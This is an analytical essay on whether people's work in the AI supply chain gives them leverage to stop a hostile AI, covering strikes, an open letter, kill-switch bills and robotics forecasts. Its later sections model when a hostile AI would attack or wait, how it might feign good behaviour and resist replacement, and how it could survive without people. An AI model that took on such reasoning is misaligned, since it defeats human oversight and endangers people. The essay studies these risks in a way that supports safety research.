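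On April 23, some 40,000 union members rallied at Samsung's Pyeongtaek chip complex, according to a union count reported in *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns*. Many then skipped the night shift. *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026) reports the union's claim that production that night fell 58 percent on foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, and 18 percent on memory lines. Samsung declined to comment, and the union stood to benefit from reporting large numbers.

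Automation may explain the difference. Wccftech's *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally* describes the memory plants as highly mechanized and the foundry lines as more dependent on labor. If that is right, one of the largest walkouts in the chip industry reduced a night's output at Samsung's most automated plants by less than a fifth. A longer walkout might have reduced output much more, since even automated lines need engineers to find and fix faults.

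The union had already planned a much longer strike, in which nearly 48,000 people would stop work for 18 days from May 21. Reuters (2026) reported Prime Minister Kim Min-seok's estimate that a one-day stoppage could cost Samsung up to 1 trillion won, about $668 million, and that even a brief halt could idle production lines for months. He said the government might use emergency arbitration, which forbids a strike for 30 days while a state commission seeks a settlement.

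Three days before the strike date, a court also limited the strike. According to Financial News' *Court partially grants Samsung Electronics injunction to block strike* (2026), the unions had to let safety work and the protection of unfinished wafers continue at normal staffing, or pay 100 million won for each day they disobeyed. The fine was one ten-thousandth of the daily loss the prime minister feared, so it alone would not have deterred a determined union. But an order like this lets a company avoid some of the most expensive damage from a strike, which weakens the threat to strike.

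The labor minister mediated, and the two sides reached a deal on the eve of the strike, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). The company promised a ten-year bonus plan for chip workers and an average raise of 6.2 percent. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) put this year's bonus at roughly $370,000 for each of about 78,000 employees and reported that nearly 74 percent of voting union members approved the deal.

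The solidarity had limits. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus* reported that only about 21 percent approved the deal in a smaller union that mostly represents staff outside the chip business, and that resentful workers slowed down their work after the vote.

Tens of thousands of people in the AI supply chain can therefore organize within months and win a great deal. But the Samsung workers had unusually favorable conditions. They had one employer, knew exactly what SK Hynix was paying, and could promise to return to work in exchange for money that Samsung was able to pay. People who wanted to stop a hostile AI would be asking for something much harder to grant, and they might work for hundreds of companies. If they worked in chip factories, they would also have to hold out for far longer than 18 days, because existing AI systems would keep running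 on the chips they already had.

### An open letter that withheld no work

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not call for a stop or even a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

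Some signatories had common knowledge in mind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list and the 70 comments that signatories attached. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people at labs in the United States and China would see that all the others also wanted to slow down, which he thought would make coordination possible.

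The list shows that 533 people at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI signed, and each signatory knows that the others can see this too. But 267 people signed anonymously, so their teammates may not know that they signed.

The comments also show how little the signatories had agreed to. Danny Sawyer of Google worried that pacing could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly, and signed because he wanted careful planning. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. All three could support having a way to slow AI development without agreeing on when to use it.

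The letter therefore made it close to common knowledge that people shared a worry, but not that they were ready to refuse. A Samsung worker knew the date of the strike, how long it would last, and what the company had to do to prevent it. The letter set no date and made no demand on employers, and none of its signers promised to stop working. It could have included a conditional pledge, such as a promise to stop training new models once a certain share of researchers at every leading company had promised the same.

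*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that one signatory, Jacob Coxon, later resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that could kill everyone. Anthropic released new models afterward. A single resignation withholds little labor, though it may persuade others.

The list also includes people who could have done far more than resign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They had not slowed down because a company that did so alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic described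 something closer to an assurance problem: "We can't do this unless everyone does." If he is right about most companies, good evidence that the others were slowing down might be enough to get each of them to slow down too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would use that evidence to get ahead, and only enforcement would help.

### Ordering a stoppage

The best reply is that workers don't have to organize a refusal from scratch. Utilities, AI companies, unions and governments already have leaders, members or staff, and ways of giving instructions. If a company's managers decide to turn off a model, a few engineers can do it without a vote among the 100 technicians.

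An order to stop also removes most of the reasons to keep working. An engineer who shuts down a model on her manager's instructions keeps her salary, so free riding wouldn't save her any wages. She also needn't worry about acting alone, because the company has already decided.

Companies and governments have recently stopped AI work in this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. In June, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Neither stoppage required a strike, but each affected only part of the company's work, and both companies cooperated or at least complied. Stopping a system that was actively resisting would be a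 harder test.

An institution can help only if it has the authority to order a stoppage. A company can switch off its own models whenever it likes, but it may not want to. A utility usually needs a contract or an emergency to cut a customer's power. Hydro-Québec, for example, can make cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Utilities could write similar terms for AI data centers, but those terms would cover only grid electricity, and Labor Notes describes a surge of gas and diesel generators built to run data centers.

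Governments could give themselves broader powers. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, including a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

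A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the system could lose less by paying the fine than by turning the system off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). It might not have covered the incident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. In September the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill, as Giella reports. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates thinks such bills address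 the wrong problem, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and he would rather require monitoring. He may be right about today's systems, but monitoring, too, would help only if somebody had the power to act on the results.

Institutions with the authority to act may still be slow, even though the physical step can be quick. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut off about 10,500 megawatts of demand to keep the system from collapsing. But Texas had rules for power shortages, and operators could see the shortage on their instruments. Evidence about a hostile AI would be less clear, and Lieu's bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. An official who feared that a shutdown would kill people, as Hoover did in 1931, might hesitate even longer.

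Institutions can also use their powers to keep people working. South Korea's government prepared to forbid the Samsung strike because it feared for the economy, and a government whose hospitals and army relied on an AI could do the same to technicians who tried to stop it. Unions have their own interests too. In *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, Bomey (2026) quotes a labor scholar as saying, "There is no single voice for labor." He reports that the electricians' and plumbers' unions have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight bans on building data centers, while the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want limits on driverless vehicles.

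An apprentice in one electricians' union local in Columbus, Ohio, told Labor Notes that data centers provide 60 percent of the local's work. An official of the same union near Washington argued that if unions refused the jobs, the work would move to states where unions are weaker. His union faces the same difficulty as a single technician, since its members would give up a lot by refusing and might not stop anything.

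Countries face it as well. A government might hesitate to stop its most capable AI if it thought a rival would keep going. How much this matters depends on how sure the government is of the danger. If an AI is plainly attacking its own country, the country gains by stopping it, whatever rival countries do. But if the AI is only a few percent likely to be hostile, losing an economic or military lead may look like the larger risk. Most decisions will have to be made while the danger still looks small.

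When a system runs in several countries but one company controls all the machines, that company can turn them off everywhere, and an order from its home government may be enough. If copies have spread to machines that other people control, every country that hosts a copy has to act to stop the system. Suppose each government independently has an 80 percent chance of ordering a stoppage. The chance that all of them order one is 51 percent for three countries and 33 percent for five.

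Governments that received the same evidence at the same time would be more likely to act together. They would still have to trust that evidence, and each would want to know that the others had shut their machines down. The signatories of the July letter asked for tools to check this across borders, among other things. The Decoder reports that tools for coordinating at the frontier do not exist yet.

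## How many people an AI needs, and how replaceable they are

As machines take over more of the work, an AI needs fewer workers, but the number who must refuse to work before the AI stops can rise.

### Tens of millions of people, or a few hundred

In a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track how that number changes.

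The world's 22.6 million electricity workers, 2.2 million chip workers and roughly 2.3 million data center staff add up to about 27 million, so her guess is reasonable as a count of everyone whose work AI draws on. But most of them mainly serve other customers. Data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and 1.5 percent of its electricity workers is about 340,000 people. An AI willing to cut off everyone else's electricity could probably manage with far fewer than 27 million workers. It would still need more than its proportional share, because a long power line needs about the same crew whether it serves one customer or a thousand.

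Cotra's worry about coerced people and willing defectors applies once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. If one adult in a thousand would help a hostile AI, it would have more than five million helpers worldwide. That is far too few to replace 27 million workers, but more than enough to fill a thousand jobs if they could learn the work.

She asked Lee to imagine millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with people filling the gaps, like the workers in highly automated factories who still pick things up and put them down. Lee didn't think thousands of people would be enough, because somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and crawl under buildings to connect it. Even if a robot does 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do the rest. Lee didn't know whether such jobs would take millions of people or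 hundreds of millions, but he was sure they would take more than thousands.

Because the many people an AI needs are spread out, they are hard to coerce, but they would also find it hard to organize. A miner in Chile and a cable technician in Ohio, for example, have no union in common.

Lee also argued that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could use bad robots instead, repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would spend years depending on a thousand people. But it also suggests that the need for people could fall suddenly from thousands to zero, which might leave the last few thousand workers little time to use whatever power they had.

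### When an AI might need nobody

Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain and copy themselves without people. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee's doubts come from years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects humanoid robots to be much harder, because their hands are clumsy, they break down, and they can't heal as people do. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take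 another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones.

Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If she's right, better AI could make the robots that factories already make useful. She also thinks AI systems far smarter than people might skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades.

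They also disagreed about *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, since thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out the rest by trial and error.

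It is less clear how profitable this would be. Lee doubted that chip factories would run much faster without people, since they have probably automated most of their routine tasks already. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps TSMC build and staff new factories is valuable. Her argument is stronger than Lee's for chip factories, but as the moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out, it is weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs at those suppliers without anyone having to automate each one separately.

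Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if robots failed to take over more of the work at places like TSMC and power plants. She would also like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how fast factories are making humanoids. Lee is watching how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would expect people to remain essential for carrying parts to specialized machines and repairing those machines.

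Shipments of humanoid robots have since risen, which favors Cotra's view. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100. Chinese industry groups give higher figures, including one of more than 40,000 for China alone, quoted in Liao Yifan's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

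Most of these robots don't do the work an AI would need. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that over 60 percent of the robots in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that production had been doubling every six months. They called the trend probably anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and few buyers wanted the robots for productive work.

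Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoid robots factories could make if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. They thought factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main shortage would be of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Their estimate assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots, so it may be too low for a world with much smarter AI. Reaching 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, so an AI that followed this path would need a great deal of human help before it could replace human labor with robots.

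Repairs, which Lee raises as a concern, can matter as much as the production rate. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted a week, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted ten years, the number would eventually reach 100 million.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

An industry can partly do without people long before removing them would increase its output. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided this progress into three stages, based on how an industry's output would change if its human workers or its machines disappeared.

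*Adequacy* is the first point at which machines could produce anything by themselves. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if every farm worker stopped, the machines would sit idle and people would starve. *Parity* comes when losing the AI systems would slow an industry more than losing all the people. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

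The table applies these stages to an invented example of AI production, in which people and AI together produce 100 units a year and people without AI would produce 20. Cotra uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip factories and power plants.

| Stage | What AI produces without people | What a refusal by everyone would cost the AI |
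|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 100 |
| Just past adequacy | 5 | 95 |
| Just past parity | 25 | 75 |
| Just past supremacy | 105 | Nothing; it gains 5 |

In the earlier bargaining example, the AI's refusal raised the chance of a stoppage by 40 percentage points, and complying meant giving up 10 units. The AI would therefore give in only if it would lose more than 25 units in a stoppage. So people who acted together would still have leverage after parity, until the AI could produce more than 75 units alone.

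Adequacy matters more to people who want to shut the AI down. Once AI systems can keep production going without people, even if only barely, a strike by every worker in the world would slow them but not stop them. People would have to switch off or destroy the machines.

Cotra thought AI research was already close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. Parity in research might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. The resulting systems would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's do. After that, she thinks, reaching the same three stages in AI production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Lee would presumably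 say Cotra understates the physical work involved, because he expects building and maintaining the machines to take decades.

It would be hard to tell when AI production had reached adequacy, since nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it. In January, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected an ambiguous period in which people still did odd jobs throughout the supply chain and it wasn't clear how irreplaceable they were. A strike during that period would be risky for both sides, because it could show either that the AI could manage without the workers or that it couldn't. A patient AI would have good reason to keep paying them until it was sure it didn't need them.

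### When an AI needs fewer of its technicians

A worker's own bargaining power can disappear long before AI production reaches adequacy. Suppose N people can do a job and an AI needs any k of them. It stops only when fewer than k are working, so the blocking group has

N − k + 1

people. In the data center that needs 60 of its 100 technicians, that makes 41.

Now suppose robots take over most of the repairs, so that the AI needs only 10 of the 100 technicians. The blocking group grows to 91. The AI still can't run without people, but 90 of them could resign without stopping it. When the blocking group was 41, the AI had a 46 percent chance of stopping if each technician was 40 percent likely to refuse. With a blocking group of 91, each would have to be about 90 percent likely to refuse for the same chance of stopping.

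The technicians' bargaining position also gets worse. Their combined Shapley value, a measure of their average contribution, falls from 59 percent to 10 percent of the value of running the AI. A union would need 91 members to threaten a stoppage.

But if only ten qualified people exist and the AI needs all ten, the blocking group is one person, because any of them can stop the AI by refusing to work. The table compares these cases and one in which an AI can use almost anyone.

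| People who can do the work | People the AI needs | Blocking group | Chance of a stoppage if each person is 30 percent likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 41 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 91 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 97 percent |
| 10,000 | 60 | 9,941 | Practically zero |

The effect of automation therefore depends on what happens to the 90 technicians the AI no longer needs. If they stay in town and keep their skills, they are a large reserve of replacements. If they retire or change trades, the ten who remain could become more powerful than any technician was before the robots arrived. An employer who noticed this could fix it fairly cheaply by training extra technicians, because each one would add one to the number who must refuse in order to block the work. With ten spare technicians on the payroll, 11 of the 20 would have to refuse.

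### Workers with cameras and earpieces

An AI might also find replacements without training them in the usual way. Cotra imagined people taking orders through earpieces. They would need no special skills, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and talk them through tasks such as repairing a cooling pump. Lee accepted that this could work in theory but thought it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand Cotra suggested.

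Others expect something like this for purely commercial reasons. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how fast AI could expand physical industry, describes AI-directed human labor as the first of three phases, before robot factories and nanotechnology. It could come first because it needs only smarter software and ordinary equipment such as phones. Forethought estimates it might raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would double what each worker produces, better planning would triple what firms produce, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce by joining it.

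The tenfold figure is very uncertain, as Forethought says. The tripling, for instance, comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and the best firms may owe their success to better machines or customers that an AI's advice couldn't supply. But to replace workers, an AI only has to make a newcomer good enough to do the job, which doesn't require a tenfold gain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI development, described a worker directed by an AI as a kind of "moist robot" when he spoke to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He imagined a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, that hires millions of people to build factories in special economic zones. The AI could hire people who knew nothing about construction, watch them through their phones, and tell them where to put each part.

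If 10,000 adults near a data center could do its repairs under an AI's direction, nearly all of them would have to turn down the work before the AI ran short of technicians. The AI would need as much physical labor from humans as before, but it could replace almost any individual worker. The workers might also know less than today's technicians about what their work supports, because they could follow instructions one at a time without understanding the machine.

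In some jobs, skilled workers would stay hard to replace for longer. An AI can't talk a beginner through a weld that takes practiced hands, and few people would work on a live power line because an AI told them it was safe. An AI also can't pass on what it doesn't know, so Lee's point about tacit knowledge applies here too. Recordings from cameras worn by skilled workers could gradually supply that knowledge, and might help train those workers' replacements.

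### Chokepoints can help either side

A *chokepoint* is a step in the supply chain that few people or firms can perform and that the rest of the chain depends on. If a vital machine needs ten engineers to keep it running, and no one else can do their work, any one of them can stop the system. But anyone who wants to keep the system going has only ten people to win over, guard or threaten. Paying each of them $10 million a year would cost $100 million a year, which is little compared with the billions a large data center costs.

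Suppose an AI and its allies have a 95 percent chance of keeping any one essential engineer at work, by whatever means. If they need ten such engineers, they have about a 60 percent chance of keeping them all. If they need 100, the chance is less than 1 percent. An AI is therefore more secure when it depends on a few irreplaceable people than on many, and most secure when it can replace them all.

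The best-known chokepoints are companies. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that advanced chipmaking is extremely centralized and that its factories are vulnerable to governments, though not to terrorists. It concludes that regulating these factories worldwide could delay brain emulation, which means running a simulated human brain on a computer. The same reasoning applies to other software that needs many advanced chips.

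This concentration gives governments and company directors much more power than it gives most chip workers. TSMC's directors could stop most production of leading AI chips with one decision, while a single engineer is one of more than 90,000 employees. A government could also protect production more easily because it is concentrated, by guarding a handful of sites or forbidding strikes there.

### How simple could an AI's chip industry be?

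These chokepoints exist in an industry that people built to make excellent chips cheaply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that an AI trying to survive could manage with something much simpler. He was replying to a critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the first part of his 2025 series about the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI.

The critic had said that robots, chips and solar panels would stop working within weeks or months if modern civilization collapsed. Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone drops dead and one AI remains. The AI is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single chip, and has a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes thought GPUs could last for decades if treated carefully. The robots could collect more chips from nearby houses and then from data centers, and each chip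 would run another copy of the AI. If one robot broke, another could repair it. The AI would need a long time to learn to make its own chips, but it would have no deadline.

Byrnes thought the AI's chip industry could also avoid the machines in today's supply chain that are hardest to build. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print a whole pattern at once. An electron beam can draw finer detail, and Byrnes considered the equipment vastly easier to build, but it draws the pattern bit by bit, so it is far too slow for commercial production. An AI with plenty of time could make up for the slow speed by running millions of these machines in square kilometers of warehouses.

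The critic replied that the power grid would fail within days, leaving the AI without electricity. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for that reason. The critic said he had missed it, and accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. He still expected the first superintelligent AI systems to need much more computing power than Byrnes assumed. He thought an AI in the real world would have to automate the economy before it could do without people, which would give people time to respond.

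The disagreement is mostly about how much hardware an AI needs. An AI that fits on one chip could run on scavenged parts for a long time, while one that needs a large data center would need a working grid and a steady supply of spares. Byrnes may also be too optimistic about chips. Patterning is only one step in making them, and a factory also needs very pure materials and equipment to etch and deposit thin layers. He estimates that GPUs can last for decades, several times AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years, although the AI could run its chips more gently than a company would.

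Still, Byrnes shows that counting everyone who works in today's supply chain can overstate how many people an AI needs to survive. Lee's list of dispersed jobs can overstate it too, because it describes an economy that makes a huge range of goods for billions of people. But Byrnes's example assumes that everybody is dead. If people were alive and knew what the AI was doing, warehouses covering square kilometers would be easy to find and hard to defend.

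### How workers lose leverage without a hostile AI

Employers could cause much of this loss of leverage without any AI intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and governments even if no AI ever seized power. They think these systems serve people fairly well partly because the systems cannot run without human work. As AI takes over that work, people lose some of their ability to steer the systems.

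Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes, for example, to give unions less leverage once employers can turn to AI. Harmful industries that now have trouble recruiting could also easily hire competent AI workers.

Workers may not lose their leverage steadily. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which machines take over every task within a fixed period. Wages first rise, because machines make people more productive at the remaining tasks. They then collapse before automation is complete, because too many people compete for too few tasks. The model illustrates a possibility and doesn't forecast dates, but leverage could follow a similar path. Electricians, now in short supply at data center sites, could be in the period of rising wages. If so, workers who judged their power by their pay would overestimate it most shortly before they lost it.

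Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. If few young people train as electricians, the remaining electricians become harder to replace and could gain leverage for some years. But their scarcity would give employers another reason to automate the job.

Governments depend on human labor too, including the people who enforce their orders. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues think that automated forces would weaken this check. Until forces are automated, a government that wanted to make technicians keep an AI running would need other people to coerce them, and those people could also refuse.

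Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments care less about people they don't need, and cite as evidence states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. These states do tend to be less responsive to the public. But Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. If AI has a similar effect, the strength of a country's institutions when its workers become replaceable could matter as much as the automation itself.

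Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of human influence with measures such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Cotra's headcount would better measure whether people could still stop an AI by refusing to work, but only if it also recorded how many other people could do each job. If the number of technicians falls from 60 to 10, the headcount is the same whether those 10 have 90 trained replacements or none.

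## Restraint and cooperation without organized refusal

An AI's dependence on people might restrain it even if they never organize. Open conflict could wreck the power grid, kill the technicians and cut off spare parts. An AI that foresaw this might leave people alone even if no one threatened it. Heninger argues the extreme case, that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone.

### Attacking now or waiting

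Suppose a hostile AI can try to take over now or wait until machines can do everything it needs. Let p be the chance that an attempt now would succeed, and q the chance that an attempt would succeed once the AI is self-sufficient. Let r be the chance that people catch the AI or replace it with another model while it waits. If it cares only about taking over, and failure would leave it with nothing, it waits if

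(1 − r)q > p

If q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the left side is 0.45, so the AI waits unless an attack now has more than a 45 percent chance of success.

To succeed, the AI has to seize power and then keep its hardware running. If it has a 60 percent chance of seizing power but only a 20 percent chance of keeping the hardware running afterward, p is 12 percent and it waits. If it didn't need people, p would be close to 60 percent and it would attack. In this example, dependence prevents an attack although nobody has refused to work or even suspects the AI.

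A commenter in a forum discussion of this argument replied that an AI only needs to be confident before it attacks that it can secure a chip factory later. The commenter added that the AI could stretch its supplies by cutting off everyone else. If such measures raised its chance of keeping the hardware running from 20 to 80 percent, p would rise to 48 percent, and the AI would attack.

An AI's dependence on human labor protects better against a destructive war than against a quiet coup, because an AI that took control of a government while the power plants kept running would do little damage to its own supplies.

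The risk of replacement makes waiting less attractive for the AI. The table assumes a 10 percent chance each year that people catch or replace it, and keeps q at 0.9.

| Years until the AI is self-sufficient | Chance that people catch or replace it first | It attacks now if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 percent | 53 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 11 percent |
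| 50 | 99.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

Lee finds it reassuring that robots may take decades to replace people. The long wait discourages a hostile AI from attacking now, because it can't easily survive a war without human labor. But the AI is also unlikely to last until the robots arrive, since a newer model may replace it first, so it might gamble on an attack that will probably fail. Replacement would worry it less if it expected the next model to share its goals.

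Saklakov (2026) studies a similar choice in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* and concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will fight for control unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. In one example, the AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at every step. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to it, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the fight. It should therefore take over unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the fight.

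However, Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need more than a 51 percent chance of success even if fighting caused it no losses. The AI in the model also has no reason to delay, because its position never improves. Dependence on people changes both the chance of success and the incentive to delay, so we can infer little from Saklakov's result about an AI that still needs them.

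People may also decide to act first. Saklakov proves that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, peace is unstable, because people who understood this would try to shut it down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that each side could have a reason to attack before the other does, although both would rather cooperate. In the simple choice above, an AI that expects people to try to shut it down has a higher r, which gives it more reason to attack immediately.

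### Good behavior that may not last

An AI that is waiting for a chance to resist may do its work and accept correction just as an obedient one would, because resisting too early would make people more likely to replace it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the concern that AI systems will have an incentive to hide their true objective until people can no longer interfere.

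Years of good behavior would therefore be weak evidence about a dependent AI's goals. Suppose someone thinks an AI is 10 percent likely to be hostile. If a friendly AI would certainly behave well throughout this period and a hostile one would be 99 percent likely to, good behavior should lower that estimate only to 9.9 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and the public complacent.

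The AI's behavior could change suddenly even if its goals stayed the same. As robots take over repairs, the chance that an attack succeeds, p, rises, and eventually attacking becomes the better choice. This might happen late, because the chance of being replaced while waiting, r, also falls as the wait gets shorter. With one year to go and a 10 percent chance of replacement, the AI in the table would attack only if its chance of success was above 81 percent.

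Waiting does give people time to study the AI or bargain with it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AI systems that conspire against people but arrive before the most dangerous ones. It suggests paying these systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. They might accept because they have no good alternative, but an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept.

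How much an AI would demand in return for cooperating depends on what it could expect without a deal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI valued every extra unit of resources equally, it would cooperate only in exchange for more than half of the universe's resources. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, it would settle for just over a quarter.

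Making an AI more dependent on human labor doesn't necessarily reduce the share of resources it would demand in a deal. If its chance of taking over now fell to 5 percent but it still had a 45 percent chance if it waited, an AI that valued all resources equally would demand more than 45 percent of them. It would settle for about 5 percent only if people were also very likely to replace it before it could do without them. The risk of replacement that could lead an AI to attack could therefore also lead it to accept a small share.

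Both sides would also have to believe each other's promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees with earlier work that people's inability to make credible promises to AI systems is a key obstacle, but considers it easier to overcome than others seem to expect. An AI's promises may be just as hard to believe. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that shifts in power could make it difficult for people and AI systems to strike credible bargains. An AI that accepts a small share today may have no reason to honor that bargain once it no longer needs people.

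### When being needed leaves people better off

Two papers from November 2026 use mathematical models to examine whether mutual need could keep relations between people and AI good for both. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when people would end up better off than before AI existed. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. *Capability asymmetry* means that the AI is far more capable than people.

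In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their well-being is

1 − e^(−sx)

where e is about 2.718 and s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything, so x was 1, and s was also 1. If AI makes people's resources three times as productive, s becomes 3, and a third of the resources leaves people exactly as well off as before. Call this break-even share h.

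The AI uses its share to pursue its goals. If people get too little to keep working and maintaining infrastructure, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what the same resources would otherwise yield. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

An AI that doesn't care about people would never give them more than 1 − θ of the resources, because it could do better alone. They can therefore gain from the relationship only if

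h < 1 − θ

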